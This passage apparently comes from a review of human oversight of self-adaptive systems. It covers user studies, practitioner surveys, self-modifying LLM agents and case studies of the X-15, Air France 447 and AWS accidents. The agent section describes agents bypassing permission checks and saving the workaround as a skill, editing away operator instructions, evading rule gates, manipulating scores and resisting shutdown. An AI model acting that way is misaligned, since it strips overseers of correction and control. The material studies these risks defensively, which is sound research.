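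These participants ranked the designs from spoken descriptions and then saw static pictures of them, but no application ever interrupted them. Kniewel and colleagues point out that adaptations would be more frequent at a real event, where someone who likes the idea of approving them might tire of doing so.

*The Human in the Loop* (Evers, 2014) reports a later study of notifications before and after adaptations. The 62 participants preferred no particular notification design, but they clearly valued understanding and control more than fully autonomous adaptation. Evers's software also lets users influence when an adaptation happens and how the application chooses one.

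Users can also influence a system's choices less directly, through feedback it learns from. *Integrating Human Feedback into a Reinforcement Learning-Based Framework for Adaptive User Interfaces* (2025) reports that satisfaction and engagement improved when an interface used such feedback to adapt to individual preferences. However, users may be satisfied with an interface even if it hides something important.

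### Directing a robot arm through its digital twin

A digital twin is a virtual copy of a physical system that software keeps up to date with sensor data. Yigitbas, Karakaya and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Human-in-the-Loop Adaptive Systems through Digital Twins and VR Interfaces*, used one to let people control a robot arm in virtual reality. Fourteen participants each sorted three coloured cubes in two ways. With *procedural* control, they moved the virtual arm themselves, and the real arm repeated the recorded movements. With *declarative* control, they placed the virtual cubes where they wanted them, and a planner worked out the movements. The twin showed the planned movements, and the participant then decided whether to send them to the real arm.

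| | Procedural | Declarative |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 173 seconds | 112 seconds |
| Cubes placed correctly in virtual reality | 39 of 42 | 39 of 42 |
| Cubes placed correctly by the real arm | 31 of 42 | 34 of 42 |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 63.75 | 80.54 |

Declarative control was faster on average, but three of the 13 people with recorded times were slower with it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average saving, calculated from the individual times, runs from about zero to 122 seconds. Accuracy differed by only three cubes. Participants gave declarative control a much higher usability score, though some complained that they could not see how the planner worked, including one who disliked "that it appears to work magically".

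The gap between the virtual and real results matters more for oversight. With declarative control, participants approved plans that put 39 cubes in the right place on the digital twin, but the real arm placed only 34 correctly. Yigitbas and colleagues attribute such differences to imprecise sensor data, which could put a virtual cube in the wrong position. An approval step based on a digital twin therefore cannot catch errors in the twin itself. In this task, a camera view of the finished arrangement would have revealed the misplaced cubes, but only after the arm had moved them.

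Both versions involved a person, so the trial cannot show whether the robot would have done better or worse alone. Participants rated the versions after using both, and some felt pushed to pick a favourite.

### Which studies measured better decisions?

None of these studies measured how well people decide whether a self-adaptive system should go ahead with a change. Some measured related abilities, and others measured only preferences.

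| Study | Main outcome | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Metzger and colleagues, 2023 | Understanding of past decisions | None |
| Metzger and colleagues, 2024 | Understanding and confidence | With and without the dashboard |
| *ACTER* | Diagnosis and correction of failures by a driving agent | Types of explanation |
| Kniewel and colleagues | Preference | Four designs |
| *The Human in the Loop* | Preference | Notifications before and after a change |
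| Yigitbas and colleagues | Speed, accuracy and satisfaction | Two kinds of control |

Understanding is probably necessary for good oversight but not sufficient. An engineer might correctly explain why the website did not add a server and still be wrong about whether it should have. Trust is an even weaker measure of oversight, because more trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy. A dashboard that led people to trust a faulty system would raise scores on a trust questionnaire but make oversight worse.

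Self-reports are also limited because people may not know what helps them. They may rate a tool as useful because it looks impressive or because they know the researcher who invited them. Metzger and colleagues included a standard questionnaire on perceived usefulness and ease of use, which helps predict whether engineers would adopt the dashboard. To find out whether the dashboard helps engineers correct a reward function, researchers would have to give them a faulty one to fix.

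Small samples make even clear preferences uncertain. If six of ten randomly chosen users prefer a design, the share of all users who prefer it could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 88 per cent. Small studies are better at finding problems, such as the misplaced cubes, than at estimating how common those problems are.

In a more informative trial, researchers would show operators a series of proposed changes, some of them harmful, and give explanations to only half of the operators. They would count the bad changes that operators approved and the good ones they blocked. Formal models of explanation depend on these two figures, which researchers currently have to assume. If explanations raised the share of operators who catch a bad change from 60 to 80 per cent, and each operator saw only one bad change, the trial would need about 80 people in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting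 the difference. Showing each person many bad changes would reduce the number of people needed, but participants would soon learn to expect bad changes, as they do in many laboratory experiments on fixed automation.

### What practitioners say

Surveys can reach people who work with real systems, but they record opinions rather than performance. Weyns and colleagues invited 355 practitioners to an online survey between November 2020 and July 2022 and received 184 valid responses from 21 countries. They asked why firms use self-adaptation, what difficulties and risks firms face, how they come to trust their systems, and what role people play.

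The researchers found participants through their own professional networks. Of the 355 invitations, 205 went to Sweden, the United States, Austria and Belgium, two to India and one to Japan. The survey therefore shows the range of industrial experience better than it shows how common each view is worldwide. It opened with examples of self-adaptive systems because many practitioners did not know the term, though one person in the pilot warned that an example might bias the answers.

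*Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation* (Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2022) used responses from 113 practitioners, of whom 35 per cent regularly had difficulties with self-adaptation and another 40 per cent sometimes did. When the researchers grouped the written answers by theme, problems over a system's lifetime, such as tuning, debugging and keeping up with changes, came up 22 times. Reliable or optimal design came up ten times, design complexity nine, and a lack of skills or experience eight.

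Practitioners named opportunities they had not yet exploited, which give some idea of what firms want from self-adaptation. They mentioned autonomous operation ten times, help with development and maintenance ten times, and automatic scaling eight times. They mentioned greater human involvement only five times, and four of those mentions were about personalisation.

Trust remains an open problem for many practitioners. When asked where they would like help from researchers, practitioners mentioned guarantees 19 times, including nine mentions of trustworthiness and five each of security and coping with unknowns. User interaction came up 18 times, but only four mentions concerned involving users. These figures count comments, so a rarely mentioned topic may still matter a great deal to the firms that raised it.

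### Why the guidelines prefer people on the loop

The guidelines say that test systems for research on self-adaptation should support people on the loop, for two main reasons. People who take part in every adaptation would become a bottleneck, a concern that the queue calculations support. Supervision can make a system more trustworthy and help prevent misuse and disuse, which usually mean relying on automation too much and using it too little. The guidelines also mention researchers' concern that people in the loop add uncertainty.

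Twenty researchers drafted the guidelines from the practitioners' answers, working in three groups at a conference. The recommendation is therefore the researchers' interpretation of what industry needs, and the published counts do not include a direct vote between the two roles.

Supervision is a reasonable default when changes are frequent and easy to reverse. But the case for it rests on workload and trust, not on measurements of how many bad changes each kind of overseer catches. In laboratory experiments, people who only watch reliable automation tend to miss its failures, so supervision might not prevent over-reliance, one of the problems it is supposed to solve. Requiring approval is still worth the delay for rare changes that are hard to undo, such as a new set of goals for DCAS.

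Weyns and colleagues also want test systems to represent different roles, including users, operators, business owners and customers. People in these roles may disagree about what good oversight is. For example, an operator may want fewer alerts, while a customer may want to know about every change that affects the service.

### Many proposals, few tests with people

User studies of self-adaptive software have long been scarce. In his 2014 thesis, Evers reviewed research on self-adaptive software and found that many publications used examples involving users, but few examined how the software affected those users. The subject has since grown enough to have its own review, Tavares and Rosa's *A Survey on Human in the Loop for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2024).

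Research on systems that explain themselves has a similar gap. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* covers 105 publications, selected from 507 search results after 154 were read in full. Most of the approaches were still concepts, few had been implemented in practice, and there was no accepted standard for evaluating them. Without a standard, researchers can report success whether they measure how quickly software produces an explanation or how well people understand it, and their results can't be compared. The search relied on terms such as "self-explaining" and "self-diagnosing", so it may have missed studies that describe similar work differently.

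Generative AI has led to many more proposals. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* draws on four research fields, partly because the main conferences and journals on self-adaptation had published little on the subject. It describes how large language models, which produce text from patterns learned in large collections of writing, could support people on the loop. The models could infer users' preferences from feedback, explain logs and decision models in ordinary language, or show the likely effects of a change so that a person could correct it.

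Such explanations could let people who cannot read a decision model oversee the system, but these people would also be the least able to notice a wrong explanation. A language model's explanation can be as fluent for a bad decision as for a good one. Trials of these tools should therefore include some false explanations and measure how often operators reject them.

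## Trials of software agents that rewrite their own instructions or code

A language model can be the part of a self-adaptive system that adapts, as well as a tool for explaining the system. A software agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. The model only produces text, so it needs other software, called a harness, to carry out its actions and assemble its input for each step. Some agents can now rewrite parts of their own harness during a job.

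### What changes while the model stays fixed

In most of these designs the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. The agent changes what surrounds the model:

- **Instructions:** standing text that the model reads, such as rules or a description of its role.
- **Memory:** notes from earlier work that the harness can retrieve.
- **Tools:** small programs that the model can call.
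- **Surrounding code:** for example, the code that selects how much of the earlier conversation the model sees.

A change to either an agent's instructions or its code can change its behaviour. For example, an agent instructed to ask an operator before deleting files may stop asking if it edits that instruction, or if it rewrites the surrounding code so that the instruction no longer reaches the model.

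How long a change lasts matters as much as what it alters. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, compare two coding agents that each find a way around a permission check. One does it once and saves nothing, while the other saves the workaround as a reusable skill, earns a high score with it and uses it again in later work. An overseer who watches only individual actions would see the same violation in both cases and could miss the saved skill.

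These agents also make it harder to separate the managing system from the managed system, because the same model uses the same tools to do the work and to revise how it is done. Engineers therefore have to create a boundary where they can put an admission gate.

### Exo: an editable policy around a protected core

In *EXO*, Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues (2026) divide the harness into a policy that the agent may edit and a protected core that it may not. The policy starts at about 1,000 lines of code and includes the prompts, the tools, memory handling and the procedure the agent uses to decide when to improve itself. The core, at about 20,000 lines, holds the history, stored files, passwords and the mechanism for replacing one version of the policy with another.

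The core guards against two dangers. A faulty edit could disable the agent along with its ability to repair itself, and an edit could erase the record of what went wrong. To protect the record, the history must satisfy

*H*(*d*ₜ) ≼ *H*(*d*ₜ₊₁),

where *d*ₜ is the stored data at step *t*, *H* is the history within it, and ≼ means that the first history is the beginning of the second. A history of A, B, C can become A, B, C, D, but it can never become A, C, D. It covers messages, tool calls and their results, and every replacement of the policy.

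A check called the guardian, *G*, controls replacement. If πₜ is the current policy, π′ the proposed one and *s*ₜ the state of the whole system, then

πₜ₊₁ = π′ if *G*(*s*ₜ, π′) = 1, and πₜ₊₁ = πₜ otherwise.

In practice, a change goes as follows:

1. The agent edits its policy code with its ordinary tools.
2. It asks the guardian to activate the new version.
3. The guardian builds the new version and checks it.
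4. If the version passes, it takes over the same task with the history and working files intact. If it fails, the old version carries on.

Under the replacement rule, if the guardian's approval guarantees some property and the first version has that property, then every later version has it when it starts. However, the default guardian checks only that the new version builds, meaning that the code can be turned into a working program. It would approve a version that builds but hides the operator's instructions from the model.

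This kind of edit is realistic. In one trial, the agent rewrote its policy so that the model saw summaries of only four earlier turns, with older strategy kept in memory. This made the agent cheaper to run, but a similar edit could drop a warning from what the model sees. A person could still find the warning in the history, but the model might never read it again.

Krentsel and colleagues acknowledge other limits. If a new version hangs, something outside it must have the authority to stop it and start a fallback. Rollback does not reverse effects on the outside world. The version of Exo intended for development gives the agent such broad write access that the protections do not hold, so an operator needs to know which configuration is running.

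### What the Exo trials measured

The main comparisons are between Exo and the same starting policy without the ability to edit itself. AppWorld is a set of tasks in simulated everyday applications, and in SREGym, agents must diagnose faults in running services.

| Measure on new tasks | Without self-editing | With self-editing |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld: tasks passed | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| AppWorld: model cost per task | $0.359 | $0.141 |
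| AppWorld: time per task | 36.5 seconds | 31.9 seconds |
| SREGym: median time to diagnose a fault | 81 seconds | 53 seconds |

The trials found gains in cost and speed, but self-editing doesn't always save money. On quests in an online game, where each quest needs different steps, Exo spent $0.28 per point, compared with $0.24 and $0.21 for two other harnesses. No trial tested whether a person could follow the agent's edits, catch a harmful one or stop it in time.

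Three AppWorld runs began with the same policy and the same order of tasks but ended with different tools. Two runs produced broadly reusable tools, while the third produced many for specific scenarios. An overseer who had studied one of these agents would still have to study the others separately.

### The Self-Healing Harness: testing a change for side effects

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent's change to itself helps without damaging something else. The agent changes only its instructions, by writing short rules. After each turn, automatic evaluators score its work. If the scores stop improving or fall, the harness posts a notice, and the agent can respond by writing a rule. A program outside the agent's reach then decides whether to keep the rule.

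Where possible, the gate replays recorded sessions with the new rule in force. It uses up to three sessions that showed the fault and up to two protected cases, which are sessions that scored well on at least some measures. Let Δ be the new score minus the old one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rule persists if

- Δ ≥ 0.05 on the measure that the rule is meant to improve, in at least one session with the fault, and
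- Δ > −0.05 on every measure in every replayed session.

Suppose such an agent ran the managing system of DCAS and kept overloading its nodes. With invented scores, the gate would treat three proposed rules like this:

| Proposed rule | Best change in sessions with the fault | Worst change in any replayed session | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a node's load before attaching devices | +0.30 | −0.02 | Keep |
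| Always start a new node | +0.30 | −0.10 | Reject |
| Attach devices in alphabetical order | +0.01 | 0.00 | Reject |

The second rule fixes the overload but uses more nodes than needed on days when load is low. A reviewer who checked only whether the fault was gone would have approved the rule.

The rules often fixed the fault that prompted them but damaged something that had worked. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the harness kept 1,244. Replay led to 383 of the rejections, and in 211 of these (55 per cent) the rule had fixed its fault but caused such damage. Replay also approved 420 rules, so one in three of the 631 rules that fixed their fault in replay failed because of a side effect.

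The true number of harmful rules could be higher or lower than 211. Agents behave somewhat differently each time, and a single chance drop of 0.05 is enough for the gate to reject a rule. Five sessions and four measures give 20 opportunities for such a drop. If each had a 3 per cent chance of occurring at random, independently of the others, the gate would reject nearly half of all harmless rules. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often repeated replays agree.

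Two protected cases are very few, however. If a rule damages one in ten of the things that used to work, two cases chosen at random will both miss the damage 81 per cent of the time. A 95 per cent chance of catching it would require 29 cases. The harness also records only sessions in which something went wrong, so each protected case is the successful part of a flawed session, and the harness never replays work that went entirely well.

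When replay is impossible, the gate monitors the next three sessions and keeps the rule if the fault becomes less frequent. With no earlier record, it treats the fault as having occurred in every previous session, so one session without the fault is enough to keep the rule. A useless rule for a fault that appears in half of all sessions would pass seven times in eight. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks where replay was unavailable, the gate kept all 70 proposed rules.

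### Sixteen paired runs, and a decline

The researchers compared the agent with and without the harness in 16 paired runs, one for each combination of four language models and four sets of tasks. The average score for completing tasks was higher with the harness in all 16. Most differences were small, and only two had a 95 per cent confidence interval that excluded zero. The larger was a rise from 0.669 to 0.701 on simulated customer service for a shop. Sixteen results in the same direction would be very unlikely by chance if the runs were independent, but the runs shared tasks and models.

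These runs cannot isolate the gate's effect, because the agents in the comparison wrote no rules. Tayebati and colleagues say the main missing comparison is with agents that keep every rule they write. The harness raised total spending by 72 per cent and made tasks take about 1.7 to 7 times as long.

In one pair, GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, the harness stopped helping as rules accumulated. The agent's advantage fell from +0.017 in the first quarter of the run to −0.016 in the last, while its active rules, all of which had passed the gate, grew from 13 to 70. The rules may have given conflicting guidance, or there may have been too many for the model to attend to.

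A second check replayed all the recorded sessions under the full set of rules, but it could not have detected this decline because it registered only drops of at least 0.05 in a recorded session, and the decline was smaller and spread across the whole run. Among the five pairs with enough data to follow over time, three improved and two declined, so accumulating rules do not always do harm. Still, engineers should track overall performance against a version without the rules, and perhaps limit how many can be active.

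The gate also depends on the agent not trying to evade it. The agent cannot edit the evaluators, the recorded sessions or the gate, but the design offers no defence against an agent that stores instructions elsewhere or manipulates its scores. Scores can also be wrong when the agent is honest. During development, the evaluators wrongly penalised agents for using the harness's own tools, and the researchers had to correct the evaluators' instructions.

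A rule still on trial can influence the agent's work, so the gate controls which rules persist but does not prevent their first use. This is acceptable for a rule about the order of routine steps, but a rule that allows the agent to delete files should have to pass the gate before it takes effect.

### Does undoing one change undo its effects?

Both designs make changes easy to find and reverse. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, argues that reversing the visible change may not be enough. An agent can change in several layers, including its description of itself, its memory and, in some systems, its weights. While an edited self-description is in force, it affects what the agent does and remembers. Restoring the old description leaves those memories in place. Tallam calls this the ratchet problem, and it gets worse the longer people wait to intervene.

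The layer that changes most often may not be the hardest to govern. Tallam scores each layer with the formula

load = rate of change × influence × (1 − reversibility) ÷ (observability + 0.05).

Using values that Tallam guessed for illustration, the formula gives a self-description a score of 0.02 and memory a score of 0.61. The self-description scores lower, even though it changes faster, because people can easily read and restore it. The formula is a way to think about priorities, and no measurements support it.

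Tallam tested the argument with a small experiment on the model GPT-4.1 mini. The original description specified careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and the edited one specified brief, decisive answers. The model answered five workplace problems, such as whether to install a security patch, and a second model scored how decisive the answers were.

| Condition | Decisiveness |
|---|---|
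| Original description, no memory | 2.0 |
| Edited description, with memory built up under it | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 5.4 |

The share of the change that survived was (5.4 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

This shows that memory can outlast the instruction that shaped it, but the persistence was not necessarily a fault. The memories came from exchanges in which users asked for speed and confidence. Restoring the description did not cancel those requests, so an agent that still followed them might have been doing what its users wanted.

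A second trial used models from two companies and measured how far answers moved from the original in wording and meaning. Much of the difference remained after the description was restored. However, the "memory" was a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers unrelated to the tasks, and the original condition had no such text. Any added text might have changed the answers, and Tallam acknowledges that the trial cannot separate this explanation from a lasting effect of memory. A condition that restored the description and cleared the memory would help separate the two.

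The argument applies to Exo. Suppose the agent removes a testing step from its policy and then writes in its memory that testing is unnecessary. Rolling back the policy restores the step, but the agent may read the note and remove the step again. Exo keeps earlier versions of memory, so an operator can restore the memory as well as the policy. The operator also needs to restore the working files and branch the history from the same moment, because the agent can still read the later history. Exo supports each of these operations separately, which is flexible but makes it easy to miss one.

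The Self-Healing Harness has a less obvious version of the problem because it tests each new rule alongside the rules already in force. If an operator withdraws the tenth of 70 rules, the later ones will have been tested with that rule in place, and some may have worked only because of it. The gate should therefore retest the later rules, starting with any that address the same kind of task as the withdrawn rule.

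### Where the person comes in

In both Exo and the Self-Healing Harness, people do most of the oversight before the agent starts work, by writing the gate, choosing what it measures and setting its thresholds. They can read the changes afterwards, in code or ordinary language, but neither design requires them to. The harness posted 268 notices marked as needing a human across its 16 runs, but the trial did not study how people respond to them.

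Krentsel and colleagues suggest that a future guardian could show a person the proposed change, the reasons for it and the test results, then wait for approval. The replacement rule would stay the same, and the person's answer would set the value of *G*. The agent's ordinary work would remain automatic. The automatic tests could run first, so that the person reviews only changes that have passed.

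### Ouroboros: an operator stop outside the agent

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent of the same name that can rewrite its own core code. It gives its owner more control, but only at certain points. The owner selects one of three modes. The first blocks all changes to the agent's own code, the second allows ordinary changes but protects the files that govern the agent, and the third allows changes to protected files after review by a panel of language models. The software also compares the proposed change before and after review, so that nobody can alter it in between.

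The operator can stop the agent by typing "/panic" on a private channel. A supervising program reads the command before the agent does and ends all the agent's processes. Under the agent's written principles, no code, prompt or argument may delay or get around the stop. The supervising program matters more than this rule, which would be weak protection by itself because it works only if the agent follows it. A spending limit is also set outside the agent, which cannot raise it with its ordinary tools.

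The longest public trial is of an agent called Hope, which ran for 161 days up to 6 August 2026 and communicated with about 3,600 people. It made 1,085 changes to itself. Members of the public could report faults and suggest improvements, but they had no authority over its changes, and the agent decided which reports and suggestions to pursue. For example, when people noticed that it sometimes sent the same message twice, the agent traced and corrected the fault.

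Razzhigaev and colleagues report no case in which the agent resisted a shutdown. This is encouraging, but they do not say how many times operators tried to stop it, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate. In one incident, most of the agent's unsaved work disappeared and its rescue software activated before an operator could reset the system. Such software is useful, but it could also interfere with a reset that the operator wanted, which is a good reason to keep the stop control outside anything the agent can rewrite.

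The review panel blocked 63.5 per cent of recent attempts. Without an independent check of those decisions, it is unclear whether the panel was careful, the agent proposed many bad changes, or the panel rejected good ones. The language models on the panel may also share blind spots with the agent. The panel reviewed 1,522 of Hope's attempts, or between nine and ten a day if they were spread over the whole trial. One person could probably have looked at each of them at least briefly, so volume alone does not explain why models reviewed them.

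Ouroboros also shows that an agent's underlying model may not stay fixed. The agent can switch to another provider's model, which could change its abilities, its costs and what it refuses to do, even if its instructions stay the same. Razzhigaev and colleagues therefore treat the choice of model as a setting to audit. The agent's high benchmark scores came from versions with self-modification switched off, so they don't show how safely it changes itself.

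### EvoMaestro: people steering the evolution of a program

Of the systems covered here, only EvoMaestro has a controlled user study. It supports program evolution, in which a language model repeatedly modifies candidate programs, software scores them, and the better ones usually become the starting points for the next round. The model changes a separate program rather than its own harness, but people have similar trouble following a growing number of automatic changes.

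*EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) lets an expert intervene while the process runs. "Suggest" gives the model advice about how to change a program, "Merge" combines two programs, and "Ban" stops a program from becoming a parent again. The expert can also let the process run freely, pause it between rounds or create one program at a time.

Twelve people with experience in algorithm design or optimisation used EvoMaestro and an existing interface, for 25 minutes each. They rated EvoMaestro higher for understanding, averaging 6.20 out of 7 against 4.65, and reported a lower workload. Both measures were self-reported, and the study did not compare the quality of the final programs. The existing interface had no controls for steering, so people using it could only write down what they would have done. Three of the twelve had also taken part in the interviews that shaped EvoMaestro's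 design, which may have made them more favourable towards it.

In a longer demonstration, one of the paper's co-authors used EvoMaestro for about 16 hours over seven days to improve a program for routing traffic in a computing cluster. He noticed that the best program ran for at most 20 of the 50 seconds allowed. He suggested that it keep searching until just before the limit, and its score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500. He also merged the original version with another program, and the result scored 45,000. He contributed something specific that the automatic process had not yet used, but there was no matching run without him, so the process might have found the same improvements by itself.

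Participants gave their highest rating to a chat assistant that explains the code. Liang and colleagues warn that its explanations can be plausible but wrong, and the study did not test whether people noticed the errors. Bans have a limit similar to the ratchet problem, because each ban applies to only one program. Descendants that already contain its idea may keep evolving unless the expert finds and bans them too.

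## Accidents and outages in deployed systems

Few of the trials above tested what people do when a system changes itself and real damage follows, but reports on accidents and outages describe such situations. Three of the four cases below involve systems that reconfigured themselves: a rocket plane, an airliner and a cloud provider's network. In the fourth, people at the internet company Cloudflare made the change, but the mechanism they used to switch off some rules caused the outage.

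Most accidents have several causes. One way to judge how much self-reconfiguration contributed is to ask whether the harm would have occurred if the system had not changed its own settings.

### The third X-15 and its self-adjusting controller

The X-15 was an American rocket-powered research aircraft that launched from a B-52 bomber in flight and glided back to land. At high altitude its tail surfaces had almost no air to push against, so small rockets turned it instead. The third X-15 had the MH-96, a controller that adjusted itself to these conditions. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr et al., 2014) describes the loss of this aircraft on 15 November 1967 as the first and only flight accident to kill a crew member on an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control.

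The MH-96 changed its own *gain*, which determines how far a controller moves a control surface to correct a given error. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains the method. The controller compared the rotation the pilot wanted with the rotation the aircraft had. It raised the gain until the control loop was on the verge of instability and began to oscillate, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. The strength of each correction depended on two quantities:

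strength of correction = gain × effectiveness of the control surfaces.

In very thin air the control surfaces have almost no effect, so the MH-96 raised the gain to its maximum. The gain had to fall again during descent. If it stayed the same while the surfaces became ten times as effective, each correction would be ten times as strong, and the aircraft could swing back and forth instead of settling. The MH-96 was adapting a parameter, the gain, within a fixed range.

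Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct the last flight of the pilot, Major Michael Adams.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The X-15 drops from the B-52 at 45,000 feet |
| 10:31:07 | The motor of an experiment begins to arc, which disturbs the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
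| 10:31:40 | He starts rocking the wings for an experiment, and the nose begins to drift slowly to the right |
| 10:32:28 | He reports that the pitch and roll dampers, which steady the aircraft, have disengaged |
| 10:33:05 | He switches to direct control of the small rockets |
| 10:34:01 | He reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin and enters an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 starts driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed |
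| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

Adams could see the lights warning that his data might be wrong, but at high altitude he had no reliable backup for it. He had also switched his main attitude instrument to a rarely used mode, and he seems later to have responded to it as if it were in its normal mode. This resembles the mode confusion that researchers have observed in simulators, except that Adams had changed the mode himself.

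The ground controllers had more evidence. Data from the aircraft became erratic a minute after launch and disagreed with radar. One team member told the flight controller that Adams was having a control problem, but the flight controller kept assuring Adams that his heading was good. Thirty-six seconds before the spin, he said the flight was in "real good shape". Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the accident board recommended putting a heading indicator in the control room.

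The ground controllers had almost three minutes to abort the mission between the first erratic data and the spin. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if the ground controllers had aborted. Adams could also have stopped the adaptive controller, the MH-96. He was supposed to disengage it when he took direct control of the rockets, but he apparently forgot. It stayed on for another 92 seconds before the violent oscillation began. The aircraft lasted 17 seconds after that, and the accelerations incapacitated Adams, according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*.

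The electrical fault came from an experiment that nobody had been required to test under flight conditions, but the MH-96's design allowed the fault to spread. The MH-96 engaged the small rockets based on its gain, and NASA found that electrical noise could lower the gain. In one instance, the rockets performed so badly under automatic control that the pilot switched to manual.

The controller had a more direct part in the breakup. NASA describes how this kind of instability develops:

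1. The gain is too high for the air the aircraft is flying through.
2. The controller demands movements faster than the control surfaces can make.
3. The large signals hide the small oscillation that the controller uses to set its gain.
4. The controller raises the gain further, and the oscillation grows until the surfaces are moving as fast as they can.

On the X-15, the same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so a pitch command that used their full range of movement could leave none for roll. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillations produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft, and that disengaging the MH-96 controller would probably have prevented them. If the controller's gain had been fixed at a suitable value, Adams might still have entered the spin but would have had a better chance of surviving the dive.

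The adaptation also concealed faults. Over 65 flights, the MH-96 had ten electronic failures, only one of which a pilot noticed. The backup channels and the changing gain compensated for most of the others so well that only maintenance technicians found them. The controller also cancelled the slight change in balance that a pilot normally feels when the landing gear comes down. Pilots appreciated the lighter workload but were uncomfortable losing a familiar sign that the gear had moved. Bainbridge later warned that automation can camouflage failures, as it did here.

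### Air France 447: a change of control law

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The A330's computers interpret the pilot's stick movements according to a set of rules called a control law. Under normal law, the computers prevent the pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings stall, or lose lift, but under alternate law they do not.

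AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the conclusions of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau. Ice crystals had probably blocked the airspeed probes, and the readings temporarily disagreed. The autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to alternate law. The captain was out of the cockpit, so two copilots had to deal with the change. The crew then made "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path".

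The AF447 pilots could see that the autopilot had disconnected, but they had no consistent airspeed to fly by. They may also have followed bad guidance from the flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that shows pilots which way to steer. AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) gives this as one explanation of why the pilot kept pulling the nose up. Investigators had to reconstruct the flight director's commands because the flight recorder did not store them.

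The copilots had full authority over the aircraft and a standard procedure for unreliable airspeed. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither called for the procedure, and neither had training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, and before the captain returned, the aircraft left the range in which it could fly normally. FlightGlobal quotes the BEA as saying that startle and shock at the disconnection could account for the excessive control inputs, and that the lack of training made them worse.

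The self-reconfiguration removed a protection that might have prevented the stall. But the computers could not safely have stayed in normal law, because some of its protections depend on accurate airspeed. The change worked as its designers intended, leaving the crew as the fallback. An airline can prepare a crew for this role by training them in the conditions in which they may have to take over, much as engineers verify the simple controller in Simplex. These copilots had not experienced those conditions in training.

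The BEA made 25 recommendations. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Lessons from Air France Flight 447 Rio-to-Paris crash*, they included better training for pilots, instructors and inspectors, and better cockpit design. Combining the two makes sense because pilots need to know how to respond to even a clear display, and training can fail if the display gives misleading instructions.

### Amazon Web Services: automation that could not repair itself

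DynamoDB is a database service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS). Programs find it through DNS, the internet's system for translating names into network addresses. AWS's software updates the DNS records automatically as machines join the service or fail, so this is the closest of the four cases to DCAS. A component called the DNS Planner monitors the available machines and writes plans for directing traffic to them. Three DNS Enactors carry out the plans, working independently so that one can fail without stopping the others.

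On 19 October 2025 two Enactors interfered with each other. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* gives the sequence:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans.
3. A second Enactor applied one of the newest and started to delete old plans.
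4. The delayed Enactor applied its old plan to DynamoDB's main address, replacing the new one.
5. The second Enactor deleted that old plan, although it was now in use.

The last step removed every network address for the service in that region. It also left the records in an inconsistent state that prevented all the Enactors from applying another plan, so people had to repair it.

The delayed Enactor's check was a small admission gate. Its result was correct when the check ran but out of date by the time the change took effect. A system like DCAS could avoid this by repeating the check immediately before each change, as part of the same uninterruptible operation. Its clean-up routine should also never delete any configuration still in use, however old it is.

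Connections began to fail immediately, at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, so the engineers had no time to prevent the first failure. They started investigating right away but took 50 minutes to identify the DNS records as the source. By 1:15 a.m. they had repaired some of the internal tools they needed for the recovery, and by 2:25 a.m. they had restored all the DNS information.

The effects lasted another twelve hours. The software that manages AWS's physical servers depended on DynamoDB, and it now had so many servers to reconnect that attempts expired before finishing. It queued the expired attempts again, which added to the load. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this, so engineers tried several remedies before reducing the incoming work and restarting selected machines at 4:14 a.m.

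A second automatic system then made the outage worse. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic among machines, regularly check each machine's health and take unhealthy ones out of service. Some new machines worked but had not yet received their network settings, so they alternately failed and passed the checks, and the load balancers kept removing and restoring them. As the checking system became overloaded, it began to take whole groups of machines out of service.

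Suppose a customer has three equal groups of machines and needs 60 per cent of their combined capacity. Removing one group leaves 67 per cent, which is enough, but removing a second leaves only 33 per cent. A removal rule that is sensible for each group can therefore cause an outage when it applies to two groups at once. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36. The healthy machines came back into service and the connection errors stopped. Engineers switched the automatic removal back on that afternoon.

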